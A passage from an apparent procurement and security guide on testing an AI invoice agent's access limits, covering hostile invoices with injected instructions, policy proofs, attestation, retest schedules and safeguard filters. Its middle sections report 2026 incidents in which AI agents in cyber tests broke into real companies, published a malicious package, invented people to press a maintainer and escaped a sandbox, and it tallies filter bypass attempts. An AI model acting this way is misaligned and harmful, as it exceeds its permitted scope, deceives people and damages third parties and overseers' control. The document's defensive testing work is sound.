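The direct tests cover the routes people thought of. Running the agent with its model can uncover others, especially when tools fail. Yang and colleagues found that errors made models more likely to use unnecessarily powerful tools. The tester submits ordinary invoices, invoices with hidden instructions, and invoices that arrive while a tool is out of service.

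Silverlock gives an example that a tester could copy. A finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers, and one ledger entry contains an attacker's instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, but the harness rejects the call, and the network separately refuses a direct connection to the same destination. The tester should try both the tool call and the direct connection, because a call that the harness rejects never reaches the network and so doesn't test the network's rule.

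The report on these runs should give the number of forbidden calls the agent attempted as well as the number that succeeded. Suppose the tester submits 200 hostile invoices and no money leaves. If the model ignored the instructions in 197 of them and attempted a forbidden call in three, the runs tested the barrier only three times. The other 197 runs are evidence about how this model tends to behave, and a different model might behave differently.

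The logs should come from the harness, the network and the payment system. Silverlock warns against relying on the model's account of what it did, since an attacker can use the same text to influence both the agent's actions and that account. A useful record shows whether the agent read, created, changed or deleted data, how much, and on whose behalf. Encrypted traffic, activity outside the monitored paths and logging faults leave gaps in the record.

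A council can measure some of these gaps. If the tester made 40 forbidden requests at known times and the log contains only 37 of them, the log can't be used to show that nobody attempted a release last quarter. For payments that succeeded, the bank statement is a better check than any log the supplier keeps. Every payment on it should match an approval by a named member of staff.

### Proving that a policy allows no release

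A script can test access rules on a few dozen requests, but if the rules are written in a suitable language, a computer can check every request they could receive. AWS built a tool called Zelkova to do this for the policies that protect its customers' data. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes how Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Zelkova then answers questions about the formula using an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

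Backes and colleagues give an example of two policies for a university course. The first lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. The second lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that the second policy allows everything the first one does. The second also allows much more, including letting any stranger read the answers. Someone who tested it only with a student's account would have missed this. The researchers report that Zelkova answered 99 per cent of questions about real policies in less than 160 milliseconds.

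*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer policy language from AWS, also called Cedar, that was designed for this kind of analysis. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. The translation into logic is sound and complete, so if the solver finds no forbidden request that the policy allows, none exists, and if it finds one, the policy does allow it.

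Suppose that the council's payment system uses Cedar and starts with two rules:

```
// Rule 1: the agent may create drafts.
permit(
  principal == User::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"CreateDraft",
  resource);

// Rule 2: finance staff may release payments
// and edit bank details.
permit(
  principal in Team::"finance",
  action in [Action::"ReleasePayment",
             Action::"EditBankDetails"],
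  resource);
```

To check R1, the council asks whether there is any request in which the user is `invoice-agent`, the action is `ReleasePayment` or `EditBankDetails`, and the policy says yes. Rule 1 can't produce one, because it covers only drafts. Rule 2 can, if someone has put the agent in the finance team. The solver considers every possible arrangement of teams, so it reports this case even if the agent is not in the team today. The council adds a third rule:

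```
// Rule 3: the agent may never do either.
forbid(
  principal == User::"invoice-agent",
  action in [Action::"ReleasePayment",
             Action::"EditBankDetails"],
  resource);
```

Let *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> and *F*<sub>3</sub> mean that rules 1, 2 and 3 match a request. The policy allows the request when

(*P*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *P*<sub>2</sub>) ∧ ¬*F*<sub>3</sub>.

For every request the council asked about, *F*<sub>3</sub> is true, so the whole expression is false and no such request can succeed. Only a change to rule 3 could alter this result, because rule 3 overrides any permission that someone adds later.

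The council can run this check without the supplier. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a free tool that compares two sets of rules and reports, for each action, whether one is equivalent to the other, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. The council writes a second policy that allows everything except what R1 forbids. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system for generating Cedar policies, calls such a policy a "ceiling". The real policy passes if, for every action, it is equivalent to the ceiling or less permissive. For Amazon's older permission language, AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists a command that checks whether a policy grants a specified kind of access.

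### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only the actions named in the policy, so it can miss a payment released through a different action. Suppose the council adds a rule that lets the agent run reports while `run_report` still logs in as `finance-shared`. The proof is still correct, because no `ReleasePayment` request from the agent can succeed, but the agent can release money through a report. AWS's gateway has the same limitation. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only details of a call that an ordinary access rule can examine are the tool's input fields. It can't examine what the tool will do with them. The council therefore needs the inventory and the direct test of `run_report` as well as the proof.

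Someone may also have translated the requirement into a policy incorrectly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the rule that refunds are "limited to $500 or less", followed by a policy that permits only refunds of less than $500. A solver could correctly prove that this policy allows no refund above the limit, but the policy would still deny a refund of exactly $500. Here the error makes the policy too strict, but the same error in a prohibition would allow an action that should be blocked.

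The software that applies the policy needs checking too. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report that they proved properties of a simplified model of Cedar, then used millions of random inputs to check that the production code agreed with the model. Their attempts at proof exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more. The paper also explains that if a rule causes an error, for example by looking up a field that doesn't exist, Cedar ignores that rule. This can block a legitimate request if the rule was a permission, or let a forbidden one through if it was a prohibition. Cedar's validator can catch such errors in advance, and rule 3 avoids them because it has no conditions that could fail.

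Cedar also evaluates each request separately, which is enough for R1 because the agent may never release a payment. R2 is harder because whether a message is acceptable can depend on what the agent read earlier. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks the inventory.

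Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the system, observes the command's effects and tracks which files contain confidential data. In two sets of tests with coding agents, it blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, but it also wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of harmless runs in one set and 5.0 per cent in the other. It can't follow data in detail through a database query, though it can block the query. A council that wanted this kind of protection would have to decide whether its agent could work without free-form reports.

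### What attestation shows a remote buyer

The council can inspect its own payment system, but R2 also covers the supplier's servers, which the council can't log in to. A valid credential doesn't show what is running on those servers. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model. Attestation lets a machine give a remote party evidence of what software it has loaded.

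The simplest version is a signed configuration, a file in which the supplier lists the model, harness, system prompt and tools. The signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the server may be running something else. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes software that checks for this before the agent starts. It compares the running model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) with the approved ones, and stops the agent if anything differs. The published version is a simulation in which the check runs in the same process as the software it examines and produces no signed report, so a remote buyer would still have to take the supplier's word for the result.

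Trusted hardware removes part of that dependence. The processor sets aside a protected area that even the server's operating system can't read, calculates a hash of the code loaded there, and signs the hash with a key that the buyer can trace to the chip's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that if the signature is genuine and the hash matches the approved one, the buyer has evidence that the server started with the approved software. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, notes that operators can repeat the check while an agent is in service.

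The value of a matching hash depends on how well someone has examined the software. In R2, the supplier's model service is not allowed to keep invoices after replying. An independent reviewer could read the service's code, confirm that it stores nothing, build the program from that code and record the hash. Attestation would then show that the server handling the council's invoices runs the reviewed program. If nobody outside the supplier has read the code, a match shows only that the software hasn't changed.

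Attestation traditionally covers the state of a machine rather than an agent's behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes extending it to check whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorised job. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses trusted hardware to show that an agent ran a particular safeguard, but cautions that a dishonest developer could still find inputs that get past the safeguard. It recommends against advertising the result as proof of safety.

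If the supplier sends each request to a model that another company runs, trusted hardware is typically infeasible, according to *VET Your Agent* (2025), because that company would have to change how it serves all its customers. The council could then get evidence about the supplier's harness and rely on contract terms for the model.

The hardware also has weaknesses. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the protected areas of all three leading chipmakers. The attacker takes control of the operating system and puts a small, cheap device between a memory chip and its slot, which takes about three minutes. Data centre staff are best placed to do this, so the council still has to trust whoever runs the building. For R1, attestation adds little, because the limit is in a payment system that the council controls.

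### Drift and retesting

These results describe one configuration on one day. Permissions tend to grow, since an administrator may add a right to fix an urgent problem and forget to remove it. Automatically comparing the old and new policies can catch added rights before a change takes effect, even when the change looks harmless. AWS gives the example of a policy that refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition that limits the refusal to orders of more than 200 units. The longer rule looks stricter, but an order for 73 units now gets the discount. Access Analyzer can also report rights that an account hasn't used for a chosen number of days, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*.

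A tool can change while the permission to use it stays the same. If the supplier adds an optional "release on" date to `create_draft`, rule 1 still permits the call and rule 3 doesn't apply, but the agent can now schedule a payment. The council should save a copy of each tool's description and switch the tool off when the description changes. A tool on someone else's server can also change while its description stays the same, and the only way to detect this from outside is to keep making test calls whose correct results are known.

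Connectors that users add themselves can break both requirements. A clerk who links a personal file-storage account creates a destination that Annex C doesn't list. Linking the clerk's own payment login would be worse, because the agent would gain the clerk's right to release money. Only administrators should be able to add connectors, and the tester should check this by logging in as an ordinary clerk and trying to add one.

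The supplier's contractual notice of changes can prompt a retest, but the council should also look for changes itself. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's new AI Agent Standards Initiative to cover testing and assurance. Until a standard sets intervals, a buyer has to choose its own, and these would suit the council:

| Event | What to repeat | Until it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Change to an account, group or approval rule | Policy comparison and all R1 direct tests | Keep the old permissions |
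| New tool, or a change to a tool's description | Inventory, route graph and direct tests of that tool | Tool stays off |
| New connector, destination or subcontractor | R2 tests with dummy data | Connection stays closed |
| New model, harness or system prompt | Direct tests and whole-agent runs | Keep the old version |
| Change to the firewall, gateway or enforcement setting | One permitted and one forbidden request on every route | Agent's account stays off |
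| Every day | Automatic comparison of permissions; one permitted and one forbidden request | Disable the account if either result is wrong |
| Every quarter | All four steps, including the test of the logs | Treat the requirement as unmet |

The council can keep the results on one page. Each entry needs a date, the version tested and the name of the person who collected it, and a missing entry counts as a failure.

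| Evidence | R1: no unapproved payment or change of bank details | R2: data goes only where Annex C allows |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Tools loaded, accounts they use, and rights exported from the payment system | Firewall rules, a week of observed connections, connectors and subcontractors |
| Direct tests | Each request, the reply, and what happened to the money; one draft that succeeded | Each channel tried and what reached the tester's server; one permitted transfer that succeeded |
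| Policy analysis | The policy, the ceiling, the solver's result and proof that enforcement is on | Comparison of the network and field rules with Annex C |
| Whole-agent runs | Hostile invoices submitted, forbidden calls attempted, calls that succeeded | The same counts for attempts to send data out |
| Logs | Refused releases, share of test attempts recorded, and payments matched to approvals | Outgoing transfers, share of test attempts recorded, and known gaps |
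| Supplier's servers | Not needed if the council runs the payment system | Retention settings; attestation report and code review, or a statement that there are none |

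## Whether access limits hold against capable models

A tester can try only the routes someone has thought of, and a capable model may find another. In 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real companies or people during tests of hacking skill. Anthropic had stated a limit that was never in place. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had left internet access open and relied on the models to keep to their task. OpenAI had a working barrier with a gap in it. Public reports rarely cover limits that held, because organisations don't usually publish incident reports about blocked connections.

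In all three cases, the testers turned off the filters that normally block cyber attacks so they could measure the models' full capabilities. Commercial products usually keep such filters on, but an access limit should hold without them because it is meant to work regardless of what the model tries to do.

### A limit that existed only in the prompt

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents across six runs. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding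 between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither noticed until the review. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag.

The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, a model whose cyber skills Anthropic had tried to reduce in training. The exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Each time, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.

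Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the roughly one hour before the registry's security removed it, and the model then entered a security company's systems. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

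On 9 September Anthropic reported that its search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs and moved the earliest known case from April back to January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

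In its September report, Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had written that they were in a simulation. It now said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same tool results without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system.

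The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often in reruns where the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

A buyer doesn't need to decide how much of this was the models' fault. The system prompt falsely stated that there was no internet access, which is worse than saying nothing about access. The statement did not close the connection, and it may have done harm because it gave the models a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Anthropic accepted in July that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had said they had internet access.

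This account is still Anthropic's own. The company signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, with extensions allowed, but METR had not published a report on the four incidents by early December 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, covers the OpenAI incident instead. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days examining that incident at OpenAI's offices. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

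### Open access and an unstated rule

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a comparison of two simulated networks across seven models and 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run.

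In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The only limit on these agents' use of the internet was the intended scope of the exercise, which AISI had not spelled out. AISI had given no specific instruction against misusing the connection or deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. The study therefore tested how the models were disposed to act under a weak version of a rule. The reruns of Opus 4.7 suggest that a clear prohibition might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but it would probably not have worked equally well on every model. When Parkinson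 and colleagues told models to prefer the least powerful tool, the instruction alone barely changed what one small model did.

Task difficulty also affected whether agents went out of scope. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the exercise. But agents also went out of scope when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

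The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm, but three days is long enough for a payment to leave a bank and move through several other accounts. A monitor that depends on the model's reasoning may not shorten the delay. When Anthropic tried such monitors on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

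After pausing its highest-risk cyber tests, AISI tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests before resuming most of the paused tests around 1 October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing. In its later investigation, AISI (2026) stated that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The same principle suits a buyer, who will also receive new models without knowing how they behave.

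Newer models don't reliably take fewer harmful actions than older ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. But in September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

### Why six in 141,000 is not an escape rate

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004 per cent, or one run in 23,501. A supplier could present that as a record of excellent containment, but the figure doesn't measure containment. Two quantities are easy to confuse here:

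- incident rate = *P*(access is open) × *P*(the model attacks a real system, given open access);
- escape rate = *P*(the model gets out, given that a barrier is in place and the model tries to pass it).

Anthropic's figure is at most a rough estimate of the first. None of the six runs was an escape, because there was no barrier to get past. The other 141,000 runs do not count as successful defences, because Anthropic has not said in how many of them a model tried to get past a working barrier. The count of six also excludes internet visits that did not end in unauthorised access. The six runs are not independent, since four came from the same exercise and all came from environments built by one company.

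The denominator depends largely on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic's wider scan found seven runs among about 481 million transcripts, or roughly one in 69 million. That rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, although no barrier had changed.

Rates from narrower conditions are far higher.

| Runs counted | Limit in force | Share with an unsanctioned or harmful action |
|---|---|---|
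| Anthropic's July review, 141,006 runs | Varied; none in the six incident runs | 0.004% |
| AISI's study, Mythos 5, 43 runs | Intended scope only | 21% (9 runs) |
| AISI's study, GPT-5.6 Sol, 35 runs | Intended scope only | 3% (1 run) |
| AISI's study, five other models, 44 runs | Intended scope only | None |
| Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 | Stated scope, with no solution inside it | About 80% |
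| Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Stated scope, with no solution inside it | About 30% |

Anthropic is cautious about its simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network. The absence of incidents among AISI's five other models is also weak evidence, because 44 runs without an incident are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6 per cent.

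These percentages measure how often a model goes out of bounds when it can, so they are not escape rates. They vary with the model, the task and the prompt. The council needs such a figure only if it intends to rely on the model's restraint. If a supplier offers a low incident rate as evidence for R1 or R2, the council should ask how many times an agent tried to get past the relevant barrier and how many of those attempts failed.

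### A working barrier with a gap

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking skill, several of its models used a previously unknown flaw in a permitted shared service to reach the internet and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Accounts of the incident differ on whether a properly configured sandbox failed. OpenAI's documents mostly settle the question. The July statement describes an environment with no direct internet connection. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, so, unlike in Anthropic's tests, nobody had simply left a connection open. But the sandbox was not sealed, because the shared service had its own internet access to fetch software packages, and the models' isolation depended on that service doing nothing else.

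OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent obtain disallowed internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant for containment, and the tests resumed. The sandbox failed while configured as its designers intended, but the design included an outside connection that a skilled attacker could try to exploit. The case therefore does not show whether a sandbox with no outside connection would hold.

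OpenAI's new network controls are meant to prevent a single compromised workload or supporting service from providing access to the internet. If two barriers each have a 5 per cent chance of failing independently, both fail 0.25 per cent of the time. Independence is hard to achieve, because barriers that run the same software or share an administrator's password can fail together.

The council's deployment could easily contain the same weakness. The invoice agent might send scanned invoices to a document converter on the supplier's network, and the converter might download updates from the web. If the firewall lets the agent's server contact only the converter, an inspector would record that the agent has no internet access. The reachability graph should show an arrow from the agent to the converter and another from the converter to the internet. The council could then have the supplier deliver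 updates to the converter by hand, or put a separate barrier between the converter and the web.

OpenAI also found that its ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by more than a hundredfold. That is a good reason to use them, but they only make an attempt less likely and do not block it.

### Limits that held

Several limits held in these incidents, though most of them faced no real attack. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. Anthropic ran its tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, and found no deliberate attempt to escape in the three incidents it reported in July. Neither result shows whether the barriers would withstand an attack. The same problem arose when the council's agent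 ignored the hostile invoices, which therefore never reached the barrier they were meant to test.

One limit in the Mythos 5 incident did face repeated attempts to get past it, and it held. The model tried several ways to get money for an intermediate step, but all of them failed because it had no working means of payment. It then completed the step without paying, so the limit did not prevent the attack. R1 avoids this problem because the effect it forbids, an unapproved payment, has to pass through the payment system whatever else the agent does.

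Barriers outside the testers' control also limited the damage. In AISI's tests, the open-source maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. In Anthropic's test, the package registry removed Mythos 5's package, but only after 15 systems had run it. The council's bank may also catch a fraudulent payment, but the supplier cannot take credit for that under R1.

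Public evidence of access limits that hold is scarce because nobody has a reason to publish the log entry when a firewall refuses a connection, while a break-in leads to a public report and a search for similar cases. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Even a complete collection of such incidents cannot show how often limits fail without a count of the times they worked. Suppliers could provide that count by publishing how many forbidden requests their barriers refused and how many got through.

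### Configuration or capability

As models get better at hacking, buyers can expect less protection from the barriers in place. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports attacks on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI had built. The network has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers planted no route into it. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against its simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

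Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate above 78 per cent on this network. The median cost was $168. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations need to reassess their resilience now.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. AISI had also told the models to attack, so the result measures their skill, not how often an agent would attack its surroundings unprompted. The network had many connected machines and services, which made it a larger target than a single narrow interface to a payment system.

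People who think better configuration is enough can cite nearly every incident of the summer. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the environments as intended would have prevented its incidents, and the break-ins it described in July relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. AISI's agents used a connection that AISI had given them. Even at OpenAI, the way out began at a service that the designers had deliberately connected. On this view, the models' skill mattered little, and the remedy is ordinary care.

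That argument depends on people configuring systems correctly and noticing when they haven't. Anthropic and Irregular specialise in this work, yet their environments were open in tests dating from January. They found out in July, and only because another company's incident prompted a search. A council's IT department should not expect to do better without the direct tests described earlier.

The opposing view is that better models will get through any software boundary. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The OpenAI incident supports this view, since the models found flaws that careful testing had missed. So do the break-ins by human testers that Saltzer and Schroeder reported in 1975. The $168 price suggests that such attempts are becoming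 very cheap.

A rough model shows how the two arguments fit together. Let *q* be the chance that the limit is not actually in place, *k* the number of components that the agent can reach and whose failure would let it out, and *p* the chance that the model finds a usable flaw in any one of them. Treating the components as independent, the chance that the limit fails is

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

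With an invented value of 2 per cent for *q*, the results are as follows.

| Components the agent can attack (*k*) | Less skilled model (*p* = 1%) | More skilled model (*p* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 65% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 0 | 2% | 2% |

Better checking lowers *q* and would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. A more capable model raises *p*, which matters most where the agent can reach a lot of software. Removing connections lowers *k*, which protects against future models. Real components differ in quality and can fail together. *k* never reaches zero, because something has to run the agent and confine it.

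Poor configuration explains most of the 2026 incidents, but the capability argument is the better guide to what comes next. However, the evidence doesn't show that skill weakens every software boundary, because neither Zero Energy nor the OpenAI incident tested a system that gave the model almost nothing to attack.

### Which limits leave least to attack

An agent has the fewest ways around an access limit when the connection it would need does not exist. If the council's agent runs on a server with no route to the internet, it would first have to defeat the software that isolates the server, or go through another machine it is allowed to contact, before it could exploit a flaw in a website. Physical separation removes more of those options, though someone still has to carry data in and out.

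Withholding a credential is nearly as good if another system checks for it, as the payment system does for R1. But the agent may find someone else's credential, as models did in several of the 2026 incidents, so the council must keep clerks' passwords and shared keys off every machine the agent can reach. It should also have the payment system accept release orders only from the clerks' computers, so that a stolen password is useless on the agent's server.

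Filters and relays that inspect traffic are more exposed to attack. They have to accept data from the agent to inspect it, which gives a skilled model something to probe, and the machine running them often has the connection that the agent lacks. They are still worth having where a connection has to exist. The council should keep them small, limit their input to fixed fields, and give them no access beyond their single task.

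On this basis, R1 is strong because the agent needs only one narrow interface, for creating drafts, and the payment system can withhold everything else. R2 is weaker because invoices have to reach the supplier's model service, so at least one outgoing connection must stay open. The council could remove that connection by running a model with downloadable weights on its own server. That model might be less capable, and the council would have to maintain it, but invoice matching may not need the strongest model available. If the council keeps the supplier's service, it should treat the connection as the most likely place for R2 to fail and concentrate its testing there.

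## Withholding abilities with filters and tiered access

Cutting connections does little to meet R3, because the agent's ordinary output can carry attack code. If the council switches on free-text notes, part (b) of R3 depends on a filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Leading developers commonly handle dangerous skills this way, leaving the ability in the model's weights but withholding it in the product.

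### From request to fallback

A safeguard classifier scores each exchange for how likely it is to be harmful, and the service intervenes when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a cyber filter with two stages. First, a simple detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The probe sends anything suspicious to a separate language model trained to recognise misuse, and the two results together determine whether the service blocks the conversation.

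The effect of a block depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software through the API get a refusal with a category code, unless they have switched on fallback to a weaker model.

The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A document can therefore trigger a block even if the user typed nothing unusual. In the invented example, a security firm's invoice for "exploit development" might stop the council's agent, and a hostile supplier could put such words in an invoice to delay the queue. The harness should send any blocked invoice to a clerk.

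Choosing the threshold means trading missed harmful requests against blocked harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 requests in 100,000 are harmful, and that a filter blocks 9 of them along with 1 per cent of the harmless requests, or about 1,000. A stricter threshold might catch the tenth harmful request, but it would also block more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably benign, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

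### One model in two configurations

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights but different filters. Fable 5, which anyone can use, has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, some work on building frontier AI models, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Mythos 5 was released without the cyber filters, and only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software. Anthropic also planned a third configuration for selected biology researchers, with the biology filters off and the cyber filters on.

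The filters withhold a large advantage in cyber skill. In a test version of the Firefox browser with some defences removed, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4 per cent of attempts, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8 per cent. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but its flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5 about equal to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, which is true only of the product with its filters in place.

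The arrangement was still in place in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with Fable open to all users. Organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cyber security and life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's apps still send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. The two versions hardly differ outside the filtered subjects. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent.

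Tiered access lets defenders use skills that would be dangerous in general release, but the barrier then depends partly on vetting. A criminal who steals a vetted employee's login doesn't need to get past a filter. The supplier can also only sort customers by facts it can check. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A council whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have spent nearly three weeks processing invoices by hand or on another model.

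### How well the filters hold

Anthropic doesn't claim that nobody can get past its cyber filters. It expects them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is a claim about work factor, the effort an attacker needs. The system card reports these attempts to get past them before launch:

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, perhaps 1,000 hours | Two bypasses, each for one of the simpler tasks |
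| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None succeeded |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days adapting an earlier method | Exploited a Firefox flaw, but found no bypass that worked on most tasks |

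The bounty's success rate, two in 100,000 attempts or 0.002 per cent, overstates the filters' strength. Participants couldn't attack through the API, which ruled out heavy automation, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5 per cent of its tasks, though Anthropic notes that some of those tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. AISI called its results interim and warned against using its figures in hours to compare the filters' strength.

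A filter can also act late. In 410 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the cyber safeguards flagged 407, but only after an average of 27 turns. An attacker may have learned something useful by then.

The export controls followed a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration, so it classed the bypass as minor. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

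Anthropic is probably right that an attacker would have gained little from this bypass, but a buyer that had forbidden exploit code would still have found some in the output. Anthropic's draft scale for grading bypasses gives the lowest grade to any that takes an attacker no further than tools already available, while R3 makes no exception for such bypasses. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" bypass for Fable 5.1, the September version. This is reassuring about catastrophic misuse, but there could still be many breaches of R3.

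### What the filters cost legitimate users

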